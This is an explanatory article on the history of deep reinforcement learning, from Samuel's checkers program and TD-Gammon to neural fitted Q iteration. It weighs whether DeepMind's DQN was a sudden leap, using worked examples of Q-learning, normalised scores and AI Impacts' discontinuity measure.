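# Are deep reinforcement learning's breakthroughs sudden leaps or the end of decades of incremental work?

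## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

In deep reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time, using a neural network of many layers to estimate how good each choice is. The approach became widely known in February 2015, when DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, described a system called the deep Q-network (DQN) in the journal *Nature*. DQN had learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from the screen's pixels, the available moves and the score. In the company's own summary, *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the games and passed 75% of a professional human player's level on more than half.

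People have interpreted that result in two ways. Kumaran and Hassabis presented DQN as a novel algorithm and the first general-purpose agent that could learn many hard tasks from raw pixels. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still treats it as a major step, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) opens its account of the field's deep learning era with it. But Jürgen Schmidhuber, who did early work on both neural networks and reinforcement learning, told Communications of the ACM in 2016 that deep reinforcement learning is "just a buzzword for traditional reinforcement learning combined with deeper neural ...". On that view, DQN was the latest product of a line of work that had already produced a checkers program in the 1950s and a strong backgammon program, TD-Gammon, in 1992.

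Much of this disagreement depends on what people mean by "sudden", and some of it on simple arithmetic. Neither is hard to follow once the basic terms are defined.

### Learning from reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard description of reinforcement learning in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. The *agent* is the learner and decision-maker, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state*, and selects an *action*. One step later, the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and a new state.

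Breakout is an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. One still image does not show which way the ball is travelling, so the state has to include some recent history. Ideally, it includes enough that nothing earlier would help predict what comes next.

A reinforcement learning agent learns only from rewards, whereas a supervised learning program trains on examples that people have labelled with the right answers, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". The agent uses its rewards to improve its *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

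What the agent tries to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action taken at step $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives on the next step counts in full, and one that arrives ten steps ahead counts for $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. Values closer to 1 give later rewards more weight.

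The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. An agent that knew the true Q-values would have no need to plan ahead, since it could pick the action with the largest one every time. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first paper on DQN, start from a relation between these values that researchers call the Bellman equation:

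$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the next reward $r$ plus the discounted Q-value of the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, averaged over the possible outcomes. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. One action brings 1 point and ends the game, so its Q-value is 1. Another brings no immediate reward but leads to a state where the best action has a Q-value of 5, so its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The second action is much better despite its smaller immediate reward.

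The equation helps with the *credit assignment problem*, which is working out which of many earlier actions led to a reward. In Breakout, the player scores when the ball hits a brick, some time after the paddle stroke that sent it there, and most of the joystick moves in between make no difference. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley researcher who applies these methods to robots, told Communications of the ACM that hundreds of actions typically pass before the score rises. Mnih and colleagues wrote that the delay can last thousands of time steps. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) still ranks credit assignment among the hardest parts of learning to make decisions in sequence.

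The Bellman equation breaks the problem into single steps. Once the agent has a decent estimate for the state just before a reward, it can use that to improve its estimate for the preceding state, and so on backwards. Passing values back over a thousand steps can still take a great deal of play, but the agent no longer has to judge every move by the final outcome of the game.

### Why a table fails, and what replaces it

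The simplest way to store Q-values is a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. This works well for noughts and crosses because the same positions come up again and again.

A table of values fails badly for Atari. A raw frame has 210 × 160 pixels, each in one of 128 colours, which allows $128^{33{,}600}$ different images, a number of about 70,800 digits. Nearly all of these are noise that no game would display, but real play still produces far too many images for a table, since a single changed pixel makes a new row. Unlimited memory wouldn't help much, because each entry is useless until the agent has tried that action in that exact state, probably several times. Mnih and colleagues call the approach "totally impractical" because it estimates every value separately and carries nothing over from one situation to a similar one.

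*Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula that takes in a state and outputs estimated values. The formula has adjustable numbers, called weights, but far fewer of them than there are states, so changing a weight to correct the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for many others. This is the method's appeal, but a correction that improves one estimate can make others worse.

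A neural network is one such formula, made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a nonlinear rule (for instance, turning negative totals into zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. Because later layers work on what earlier layers have computed, a network can build its own features, so no programmer has to define "ball" or "paddle" in advance. There is no agreed number of layers that makes a network "deep". The DQN of 2013 had three layers between input and output, while TD-Gammon had one.

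A *convolutional* network is designed for images. It slides small filters across the picture and uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a ball in one corner also responds to it in any other. These filters need far fewer weights than units connected to the whole picture. The input to the 2013 network was a stack of four 84 × 84 images, or 28,224 numbers, so a unit connected to all of them would need 28,224 weights. A first-layer filter covers an 8 × 8 patch of the four images and needs 256. The network outputs an estimated Q-value for each possible joystick action.

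### Scoring a program against a person

Raw Atari scores are useless for comparing games, because one game may hand out points singly and another by the thousand. DeepMind therefore used a *human-normalised score*:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play scores 0% and the human tester 100%. If random play earns 200 points in a game, the tester earns 1,200 and the program earns 950, the program's score is (950 − 200) / (1,200 − 200), or 75%. A program scores above 100% if it beats the tester and below 0% if it does worse than random play.

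"Human level" on this scale means the level of a professional games tester, which may be far below the best that people can do. When the tester barely beats random play, the fraction's denominator is small, so a modest gain in points becomes hundreds of per cent. *Learning to Play* points out that DeepMind used the same design and training procedure for every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well.

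### Four senses of "sudden"

There are at least four things to check before calling a result sudden. The *ideas* behind it may be new, or they may be old ideas combined in a new way. Its *performance* may jump on a measure with earlier results to compare against. The *resources* behind it, whether computing power, data or staff, may increase sharply. And it may come as a *surprise* to experts, which depends on their expectations as much as on the machine.

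A new kind of technology often arrives without a sudden jump in results, and not only in computing. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases from the history of technology to learn whether AI is likely to advance in jumps. Penicillin was a new kind of treatment for syphilis, but US deaths from the disease show no jump of more than ten years' progress when it arrived. Nuclear weapons did produce a jump, of about 7,000 years' progress, in the energy released per weight of explosive. It is unclear whether they made explosive energy any cheaper, and the group considers the evidence on this weak.

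DQN is mixed in the same way. The 2013 paper credits earlier work for Q-learning, a 1989 method for learning Q-values from single steps of experience, and for experience replay, which stores past steps and trains on them again in mixed order. It also credits TD-Gammon as the starting point for the whole approach. Mnih and colleagues ask what "two decades of hardware improvements" might achieve together with modern networks and scalable algorithms. Kumaran and Hassabis stress that DQN's features made it possible for the first time to combine deep networks with reinforcement learning at scale. Both accounts can be true, because a working combination can be new even when all its components have existed for years.

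The computing resources behind a result can jump even when computers improve steadily. Schmidhuber estimated that computers were 10,000 times slower per dollar in TD-Gammon's day. Spread evenly from 1992 to 2016, that is growth of about 47% a year, with no sudden leap. But a researcher who tried an idea in 1992 and returned to it two decades later would have a far faster computer for the same money. Resources also jump when a laboratory spends far more than anyone has before.

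A steady trend can cause surprise when it crosses a threshold that people care about. A program that gains five points a year on the human-normalised scale goes from 80% to 105% in five years, and the headline changes from "loses to humans" to "beats humans". When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, won four games out of five against the world's best player in 2016, the result surprised the champion himself, according to Communications of the ACM. Only the record of earlier programs can show whether Go programs had been on course for such a win.

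### Measuring a jump in years

Of the four senses, the jump in performance is the easiest to quantify. AI Impacts defines a *discontinuity* as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolating past progress, and measures it by how many years early the progress came.

Suppose a program's human-normalised score rose from 40 to 45 last year and reaches 75 this year. If the earlier trend was linear, at 5 points a year, the extra 30 points amount to 6 years of progress. If it was exponential, at 12.5% a year, the number of years $n$ satisfies $45 \times 1.125^n = 75$, so $n = \ln(75/45)/\ln(1.125)$, or about 4.3 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* then subtracts the one year that actually passed, which gives a discontinuity of 5 years for the linear trend and about 3.3 for the exponential one.

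The answer can also depend on the units. Suppose these are scores in the game from the earlier example, where random play earns 200 points and the tester 1,200. In raw points, the program went from 600 to 650 to 950. Using raw points leaves the straight-line answer unchanged but alters the growth answer, because the normalised scale sets random play at zero, which changes every percentage increase.

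| Assumed earlier trend | Years of progress in the new score | Discontinuity after subtracting one year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, either scale | 6 | 5 |
| Steady growth, human-normalised score | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Steady growth, raw points | 4.7 | 3.7 |

The program is the same in every row. Two earlier scores are not enough to determine whether a trend is a line or a curve, so someone has to choose. Researchers at AI Impacts use their judgment, lean towards exponential growth in unclear cases, and call a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

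The choice of trend curve can matter much more than in this toy case. Assuming linear or exponential progress, AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of ten years or more in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. Assuming a hyperbolic curve, where the growth rate keeps rising, it found none. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

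AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years' progress at the previous rate and calls a jump large if it reaches a hundred, so none of the figures in the table would make its list. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 helped set off the deep learning boom, did not make it either, because it was no more than ten years ahead of trend in its error rate, or in the logarithm or inverse of that rate. The evidence for this is limited, since the earlier trend came from only two years of competition data. A fixed threshold in years is also harder to reach in a fast-moving field, where a decade at the previous rate is a lot of progress. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier results before it will call anything a jump, so its method cannot be applied to a brand-new benchmark, and the Atari benchmark was young when DQN appeared.

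## From a checkers program to TD-Gammon, 1950s to 1995

Much of the method behind DQN was more than twenty years old when DeepMind applied it to Atari games in 2013. Its oldest element is correcting a guess with a later, better-informed one. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had this working in a checkers program in the 1950s.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel programmed an IBM 701 to play checkers in 1952. In 1955 he finished a version that learned, and he showed it on television in February 1956. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer after 8 or 10 hours of play.

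The program looked at least three moves ahead and scored the positions it reached, assuming that each side would make its best move. A position's score was a weighted sum of 16 measurements, such as how freely each side could move, plus a term for the balance of pieces. The 16 came from Samuel's list of 38, and the program replaced any that seemed to contribute little.

Samuel's program learned the weights by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score of its previous position with the score it now obtained by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so Samuel's rules gave more weight to the measurements that had counted in the position's favour, and they did the reverse if it was lower. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. After three losses, the program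 set Alpha's heaviest weight to zero, a crude way to get it learning again when it was stuck.

A program that learns from its own later guesses could make its scores agree perfectly by giving every position the same score. Samuel saw that his program might end up measuring something useless, like the number of squares on the board, and prevented this by fixing the piece term so that learning could not alter it. In another version, which memorised some 53,000 positions with their scores, he reduced a score slightly for every move it was passed back through, so that a quick win outranked a slow one. Later methods use the discount rate $\gamma$ for much the same purpose.

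In a first test of 28 games, Alpha played extremely poorly for seven games and then improved. Fairly good amateurs who tried it during games 15 to 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it seemed to be a better-than-average player. Its learning was erratic, though, and at least 20 different measurements held the largest weight at some point. Eight years later, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* a much stronger program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

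*Game Playing*, part of Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, called the checkers program "spectacularly far ahead of its time". But the program depended on Samuel's list of measurements. He wanted it to invent its own and found no satisfactory way to do it. He also considered neural networks, which might have led to general-purpose learners, but judged that the networks anyone could then build were far too small.

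### From Bellman's equation to Q-learning

Samuel's program could improve its scores but had no exact definition of a correct score. The mathematician Richard Bellman had supplied such a definition, the Bellman equation, in the 1950s while studying decisions made in many stages. His method for solving it, *dynamic programming*, starts from arbitrary values and applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing.

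The answers are exact, but the method needs the probability of every outcome of every action and has to go through every state. Backgammon has more than $10^{20}$ positions. A computer that updated a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years for one sweep.

Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson built a learner in 1983 that needed no such probabilities. Its task was to keep a pole upright on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. They divided the possible combinations of position, angle and speed into 162 boxes, and the learner received a signal only when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track. One part of the system chose the pushes. Another learned to predict failure, and changes in its prediction provided immediate feedback on the latest push. Researchers now call these parts the actor and the critic. The system still relied on a table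 of boxes that people had drawn up by hand.

In 1988 Sutton worked out the critic's learning rule as a general method, *temporal-difference learning*, which improves a prediction by moving it towards a later prediction. One of his examples shows why this can be better than waiting for the result. Suppose a player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to a familiar one that loses 90% of the time, but the player then wins by luck. A learner that waits for the outcome will conclude that the unfamiliar position was good, whereas a temporal-difference learner moves its estimate towards the 10% chance of winning it had already estimated for the familiar position, which is much closer to the truth.

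The values in this scheme belong to states. That is enough for a board game, because a program that knows the rules can list the position each legal move would produce and take the best. An Atari player has no such list, since nobody has told it what the screen will look like after a push on the joystick. Chris Watkins solved this in his 1989 thesis with *Q-learning*, which attaches the values to actions. After each step, the learner makes this change:

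$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the Q-value moves toward its target. If an action brings a reward of 1, the discount rate is 0.9 and the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the current Q-value is 2, the gap is 3.5, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the Q-value by a tenth of that, to 2.35.

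As a tutorial on the blog EFAVDB explains, this replaces Bellman's average over all possible outcomes with the one outcome that occurred, and replaces the true value of the next state with the learner's current guess. Both substitutions introduce errors, but these can average out over many small updates. The target uses the best next action even if the learner then takes a different one, so the learner can explore with poor moves and still learn the value of good ones. It can also learn from old experience. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-values stored in a table converge to the correct ones if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate suitably, but their proof does not cover neural networks.

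### REINFORCE and experience replay

Ronald Williams took a different route with REINFORCE, which he proposed in 1987 and published in full in 1992. It needs no values at all. The program has adjustable numbers $\theta$ that determine the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action, plays an episode, and then changes those numbers in proportion to the return $G$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

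The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Suppose a program chooses between two actions, each with a probability of 50%, and computes those probabilities by passing a single number through an S-shaped curve. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the chosen action's probability to about 51% if the return was 1, and to about 62% if it was 10.

Plain REINFORCE reinforces every action in a lucky episode equally, including the mistakes. It learns slowly because it can only separate good moves from bad by averaging over many episodes. DQN did not use REINFORCE, but several methods for training language models descend from it.

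Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, was interested in robots, for which every step of experience takes time and causes wear. To learn more from each step, he introduced experience replay, which stores past steps and reuses them for training, in work published in 1992 and 1993. Replay also speeds up credit assignment. If a reward arrives after 20 steps, one-step Q-learning with a table needs 20 runs along the same path before the reward affects the value of the first step. Replaying the stored steps from last to first needs only one pass. Lin's learners represented their Q-values with small neural networks, so even the combination of Q-learning, a neural network and replay dates from the early 1990s.

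### How TD-Gammon learned

Before TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built Neurogammon, a neural network that learned backgammon from records of expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), he set out to compare that approach with a network that learned only from its own games.

Backgammon players roll two dice and race their pieces in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so looking ahead creates several hundred branches for every move. With that much branching, a backgammon program couldn't rely on deep search as chess programs of the time did, and had to evaluate positions well instead.

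In the simplest version, the network's input was 198 numbers describing the board. *Applications and Case Studies*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, lists them. Each of the board's 24 points has four numbers for White and four for Black, which makes 192. The first signals a lone piece, the second two or more pieces, which the opponent cannot land on, and the third exactly three. The fourth grows with the size of any larger stack. The other six numbers cover captured pieces, pieces already off the board and whose turn it is. Together, the numbers mark the distinctions that matter in the game, but they include no advice on strategy.

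These numbers fed a single layer of 40 "hidden" units between input and output. Four outputs estimated the chances of an ordinary or a double-value win for each side. For each output, the weights $w$ changed after every move by this rule:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at move $t$. If the network puts White's chances at 60% after one move and 70% after the next, the bracket is 0.1, and the weights shift to raise the estimate for the earlier position. The sum also applies part of the correction to the positions before it. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the position immediately before gets half as much, and the one before that gets a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, which ties the predictions to real outcomes. Samuel's learner lacked this link. The gradients $\nabla_w Y_k$,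 which measure how each weight affects the estimate, come from *backpropagation*, a procedure that works backwards through the network's layers.

The network chose the moves for both sides, always taking the one it rated highest. Its weights were random at the start, so it played randomly, and games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 when people play. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit lone pieces and protect its own, but it needed tens of thousands to learn subtler ideas.

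Tesauro found that after 200,000 games this network was about as good as Neurogammon, which used both expert examples and expert-designed inputs. The hidden units had developed patterns of weights that resembled features a programmer might have written, something Samuel had been unable to achieve. Justin Boyan, a student at Cambridge, built a similar system for his thesis and confirmed the results (Boyan, 1992).

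### TD-Gammon against people

Tesauro gave the versions that challenged the best human players Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs as well as the raw board. From version 2.0, the program also looked ahead to the opponent's reply. It made decisions about doubling the stakes by applying a 1970s formula to the network's estimates.

| Version | Hidden units | Self-play games | Opponents | Result | Points per game |
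|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 40 | 200,000 | Other programs | Level with Neurogammon | – |
| 1.0 (1991) | 80 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | Lost by 13 points in 51 games | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 40 | 800,000 | Several top players | Lost by 7 in 38 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | Lost by 1 in 40 | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 80 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | Won by 6 in 20 | +0.30 |

The records of TD-Gammon differ in places. *Applications and Case Studies* gives 300,000 training games for the raw-board version. For version 3.0, it gives 160 hidden units in the text but 80 in the table.

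These matches were too short to prove the steady progress that the last column seems to show. Each game is worth at least one point, so luck alone would typically move the total of a 40-game match between equals by six points or more ($\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$), and doubled stakes make the swings larger. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether version 2.1 was better than version 2.0.

Better evidence came from *rollouts*, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results of the candidate moves. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games this way and concluded that its judgment of positions was "far better than mine". Players also changed how they opened. For thirty years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by exposing a piece to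 try to claim a useful point. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured a more cautious move with the back pieces, and by 1995 the old play had almost disappeared from tournaments.

The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point, more than the difference between a master's move and an ordinary one. Tesauro's explanation is that the candidate positions in any one turn are similar, so its errors are about the same for all of them and it still ranks them correctly.

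TD-Gammon's improvement from version 1.0 to 2.1 put it about 15 years ahead of the earlier trend, by a very loose estimate. The estimate uses figures from Bill Robertie, a former world champion, for how many points per game various programs would lose to the best humans. He put BKG, the strongest program of the 1970s, at 0.3 to 0.4, TD-Gammon 1.0 at 0.2 to 0.25, and version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point of equality. Taking the middle of each range, programs gained about 0.125 points in the twelve years to 1991 and then nearly 0.2 in a little over three. At the earlier rate, the second gain would have taken almost 19 years. Using the ends of Robertie's ranges instead of the middles puts the lead anywhere from 7 to 50 years, and the trend is based on only two programs, one of which is TD-Gammon itself.

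### What existed by 1995

Most of the parts of DQN were in print by 1995. Q-learning dated from 1989, and Lin had already run it with neural networks and replay. TD-Gammon's network had reached expert level by training on its own predictions. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) dates backpropagation to 1970 and the first deep convolutional network to 1979. Schmidhuber has an interest in the matter, since he argues that accounts of deep learning neglect early work, including his own group's.

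No convolutional network yet learned Q-values from raw screens, and no single design could learn dozens of games. Until 2013, most applications of reinforcement learning relied on hand-engineered inputs, as EFAVDB notes. TD-Gammon's basic network took 198 numbers that Tesauro had carefully chosen as input, whereas DQN took pixels. The target network did not exist yet either. Q-learning computes its targets from the same weights it is changing, so every correction also moves the target. To remedy this, DeepMind later computed the targets from a frozen copy of the network.

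### The hill-climbing experiment

No comparable success followed in other games. One explanation was that backgammon is unusually well suited to a program that learns from its own play, and Tesauro himself had given reasons to think so. The dice force the program into varied positions, while a self-taught chess program may keep repeating the same few lines. Pieces only move forward unless hit, so even random players eventually finish a game and produce a result to learn from. A small change in position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, which makes that chance easy for a network to represent.

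Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University went further and asked whether temporal-difference learning had mattered much. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they took a network like Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, and trained it by a very simple method that used neither backpropagation nor predictions of the outcome. They set all the weights to zero, made a copy with small random changes and had the two play each other. The games came in pairs, with the same dice and the sides reversed, to reduce the effect of luck. If the altered copy won at least three games out of four, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. Then they repeated the process with a new copy.

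After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences and released to the public. The best evolved player won about 45%. At first, only one of ten further runs produced a competitive player, because the experimenters had raised the standard for challengers too early. Once they tied that standard to how often challengers were succeeding, all ten runs worked.

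Pollack and Blair believed that these players were about as good as Tesauro's networks of 1992, and concluded that temporal-difference learning "was not essential" to TD-Gammon's success. They credited self-play, which always supplies an opponent of the right strength, and backgammon itself. In their measurements, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the two sides' pieces could still hit each other. Nearly every move could therefore still affect the result, whereas in many other games an early blunder leaves nothing to learn from the remaining moves. They advised testing the weakest possible method on a problem before crediting a sophisticated one, but did not claim that hill-climbing was as good as reinforcement learning in general.

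The comparison with the 1992 networks was indirect, because nobody had run those networks against Pubeval. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, ran each of them against it for 10,000 games. The networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of their games, respectively. He converts the gap between 55.7% and the hill-climbers' 40 to 45% to 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

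Tesauro also suggested that the hill-climbers were failing to take context into account. Pubeval adds up fixed values for features of the board, so a piece on a given point is worth the same whatever surrounds it. A network with hidden units can do better by using context, yet the hill-climbers could not even match Pubeval. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best player reached 41%, and its weights were still tiny when it stopped improving. Units with tiny weights stay on the nearly straight middle part of their S-shaped curve, so the whole network behaves like a simple sum.

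Much of Pollack and Blair's case still holds. Tesauro observed in 1995 that his own networks first learned a simple sum, which in backgammon is enough to beat a typical human beginner. He expected a simple sum to work much less well in chess or Go, where a piece's worth depends heavily on the pieces around it. Backgammon therefore gives almost any self-taught program a good start. Temporal-difference learning accounts for at least some of the progress beyond that, though it may not have been the only way to achieve it. *GP-Gammon* (2005) used genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, whereas Pollack and Blair had made small changes to weights. The resulting program won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval, a score between those of Tesauro's 20-unit and 40-unit networks of 1992.

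## Why Atari came two decades after TD-Gammon, 1995 to 2013

Researchers who applied TD-Gammon's method to chess, Go and checkers had less success, and according to Mnih and colleagues, many came to believe it worked only in backgammon. Backgammon's peculiarities were part of the reason, but there was also a mathematical problem. When a program combines Q-learning with function approximation, its estimates can grow towards infinity even if there are no rewards.

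### How the estimates run away

Suppose a program has a single weight, $w$. It estimates the value of state A as $w$ and the value of state B as $2w$. A always leads to B and the program never receives a reward, so both true values are zero and $w = 0$ would estimate them perfectly. The program starts at $w = 1$ with a discount rate of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, and it updates the weight only in state A.

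The target for A is the discounted value of B, which is 0.99 × 2$w$, or 1.98$w$. That is more than the current estimate, so the program raises the weight:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1 \times (0.99 \times 2w - w) = 1.098\,w$$

Raising $w$ by 9.8% also raises the value of B, because the two states share the weight. The target therefore moves up almost twice as far as the estimate, so the gap between them widens. The weight keeps growing and reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates. A learning rate of 0.01 would slow the growth to 0.98% per update but not stop it.

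This growth requires three ingredients, and removing any one of them stops it. The first is *bootstrapping*, where the program computes its targets from its own estimates. If it waited for the real outcome instead, the target would be 0 and $w$ would shrink by 10% at each update. The second is function approximation. In a table, B would have its own entry, and the value of A would settle at 0.99 times that entry. The third is a lopsided sample of experience. A program that learned from its own play would update at B as often as at A, because A always leads to B. If play ends at B, each update at B multiplies $w$ by 0.6, which more than cancels the growth at A.

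TD-Gammon bootstrapped with a neural network, but it trained on positions from its own current play. A Q-learner that replays old experience also trains on steps chosen by earlier versions of itself, so it has all three ingredients.

Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) offered a remedy for this kind of failure. The usual update treats the target as a fixed number, although it depends on the same weights as the estimate. Baird's *residual gradient* method accounts for that dependence and reduces the gap between the estimate and the target. In the example above, $w$ would shrink by 9.6% at each update. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the method converges under mild conditions, at least to a local optimum, even with nonlinear functions and data from another policy. DQN nevertheless used the usual update, and the 2019 paper still describes algorithms of that type as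 successful but lacking theoretical support. So the Atari breakthrough did not require a solution to the theoretical problem.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, the short version of a 1997 article, worked out when temporal-difference learning is safe. They proved that its predictions converge if the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features and the program updates along the path of states it actually visits. They also put a limit on the final error:

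$$\text{final error} \le \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times \text{smallest error possible with those features}$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how far back each correction reaches, as in TD-Gammon. With a discount rate of 0.99, the final error can be up to 100 times the smallest possible error if $\lambda$ is 0, and up to about 11 times if $\lambda$ is 0.9. These are worst cases, but a learner that is sure to converge may still converge to a poor answer.

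The guarantee fails outside those conditions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that if the program samples states in any proportions other than those its path would produce, there is some problem on which even a weighted sum diverges. They also built a nonlinear function that diverges even when the states come from that path. They called this function "somewhat contrived" and left open whether ordinary neural networks could fail in the same way.

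Mnih and colleagues report that most research then turned to linear methods, which use weighted sums of features. These had better convergence guarantees, but people had to supply the features, as Samuel had. The field therefore largely gave up the advantage of TD-Gammon's hidden units, which learned features themselves. New methods in 2009 and 2010 made some progress. One converged with nonlinear functions, but only when evaluating a fixed policy, while another could improve its policy, but only with linear functions.

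### Neural fitted Q iteration

A few researchers kept working with neural networks. In *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, Riedmiller (2005) blamed much of the trouble on updating the network after every step. Each correction disturbed the network's other estimates, and in his experience such learners typically needed tens of thousands of episodes.

His method, NFQ, stores every step the program has taken. It uses the current network to compute a Q-learning target for each stored step, then trains a network on the whole set until it fits before computing new targets. The targets therefore stay fixed during training, like the labels in supervised learning, and keeping the old experience in the training set stops new corrections from wiping out what the network has already learned. Riedmiller described this family of methods as a special form of Lin's experience replay.

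He tested NFQ on three simulated control tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of five units each. In the simplest, the program had to keep a pole upright by pushing left or right. After 200 episodes of random pushes, or about two minutes of real time, all 50 runs produced a controller that balanced the pole for the full five minutes in every test. With 50 episodes, 23 of the 50 runs did.

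Another task was to get an underpowered car up a hill by first rolling it backwards to gain speed. NFQ's best controllers took 28.7 steps on average, after about 300 episodes. Q-learning with a table of 125,000 entries took 29.0 steps after 300,000 episodes, although Riedmiller did not intend this as a strict comparison. The hardest task was to move a cart to the middle of a track and keep it there while balancing a pole on top. The learned controllers spent about a third as long away from the target as a linear controller that Riedmiller had designed by analysis.

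These results show that Q-learning with a neural network could be stable and learn from little data in 2005. But the inputs were a few numbers, such as the pole's angle and speed, so the network did not have to interpret images. Scaling up NFQ would also take a lot of computation, because it goes through its entire memory, usually 300 times in Riedmiller's work, before each new set of targets. With a million stored Atari frames, that would mean 300 million training examples per round.

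NFQ was unreliable too. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, admit that it needed a lot of tuning, that others could not easily reproduce its results, and that someone had to pick out the good controllers by hand from a sequence of varying quality. They revisited the algorithm to find out why later systems were much more reliable, and tested it on a physical cart and pole. They kept the main loop but changed the network and how it was trained. The hidden layers grew from 20 and 20 units to 256, 256 and 100, the starting weights and training procedure followed modern practice, and the network kept learning across rounds instead of starting afresh in each one.

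Lange and colleagues found the modernised version more robust and still competitive. This suggests much of the progress since 2005 came from better general methods for training neural networks, and less from new ideas in reinforcement learning. However, one of the paper's authors invented NFQ, and results from balancing a pole on a cart don't show what it takes to learn from pixels.

### Learning to steer from images

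Sascha Lange and Riedmiller adapted NFQ to use images in 2010. In one experiment, the program controlled the speed of a slot car, a toy racing car that flies off its track if it takes a bend too fast. The program received raw camera images, whereas an NFQ controller from 2008 had received the car's position as an input.

The program first trained an *autoencoder*, a network that reproduces its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The few numbers in that layer become a compact description of the image. NFQ then learned Q-values from this description. Lange and Riedmiller reported in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies* that the approach learned successful policies from both synthetic and real images, without any image processing designed in advance.

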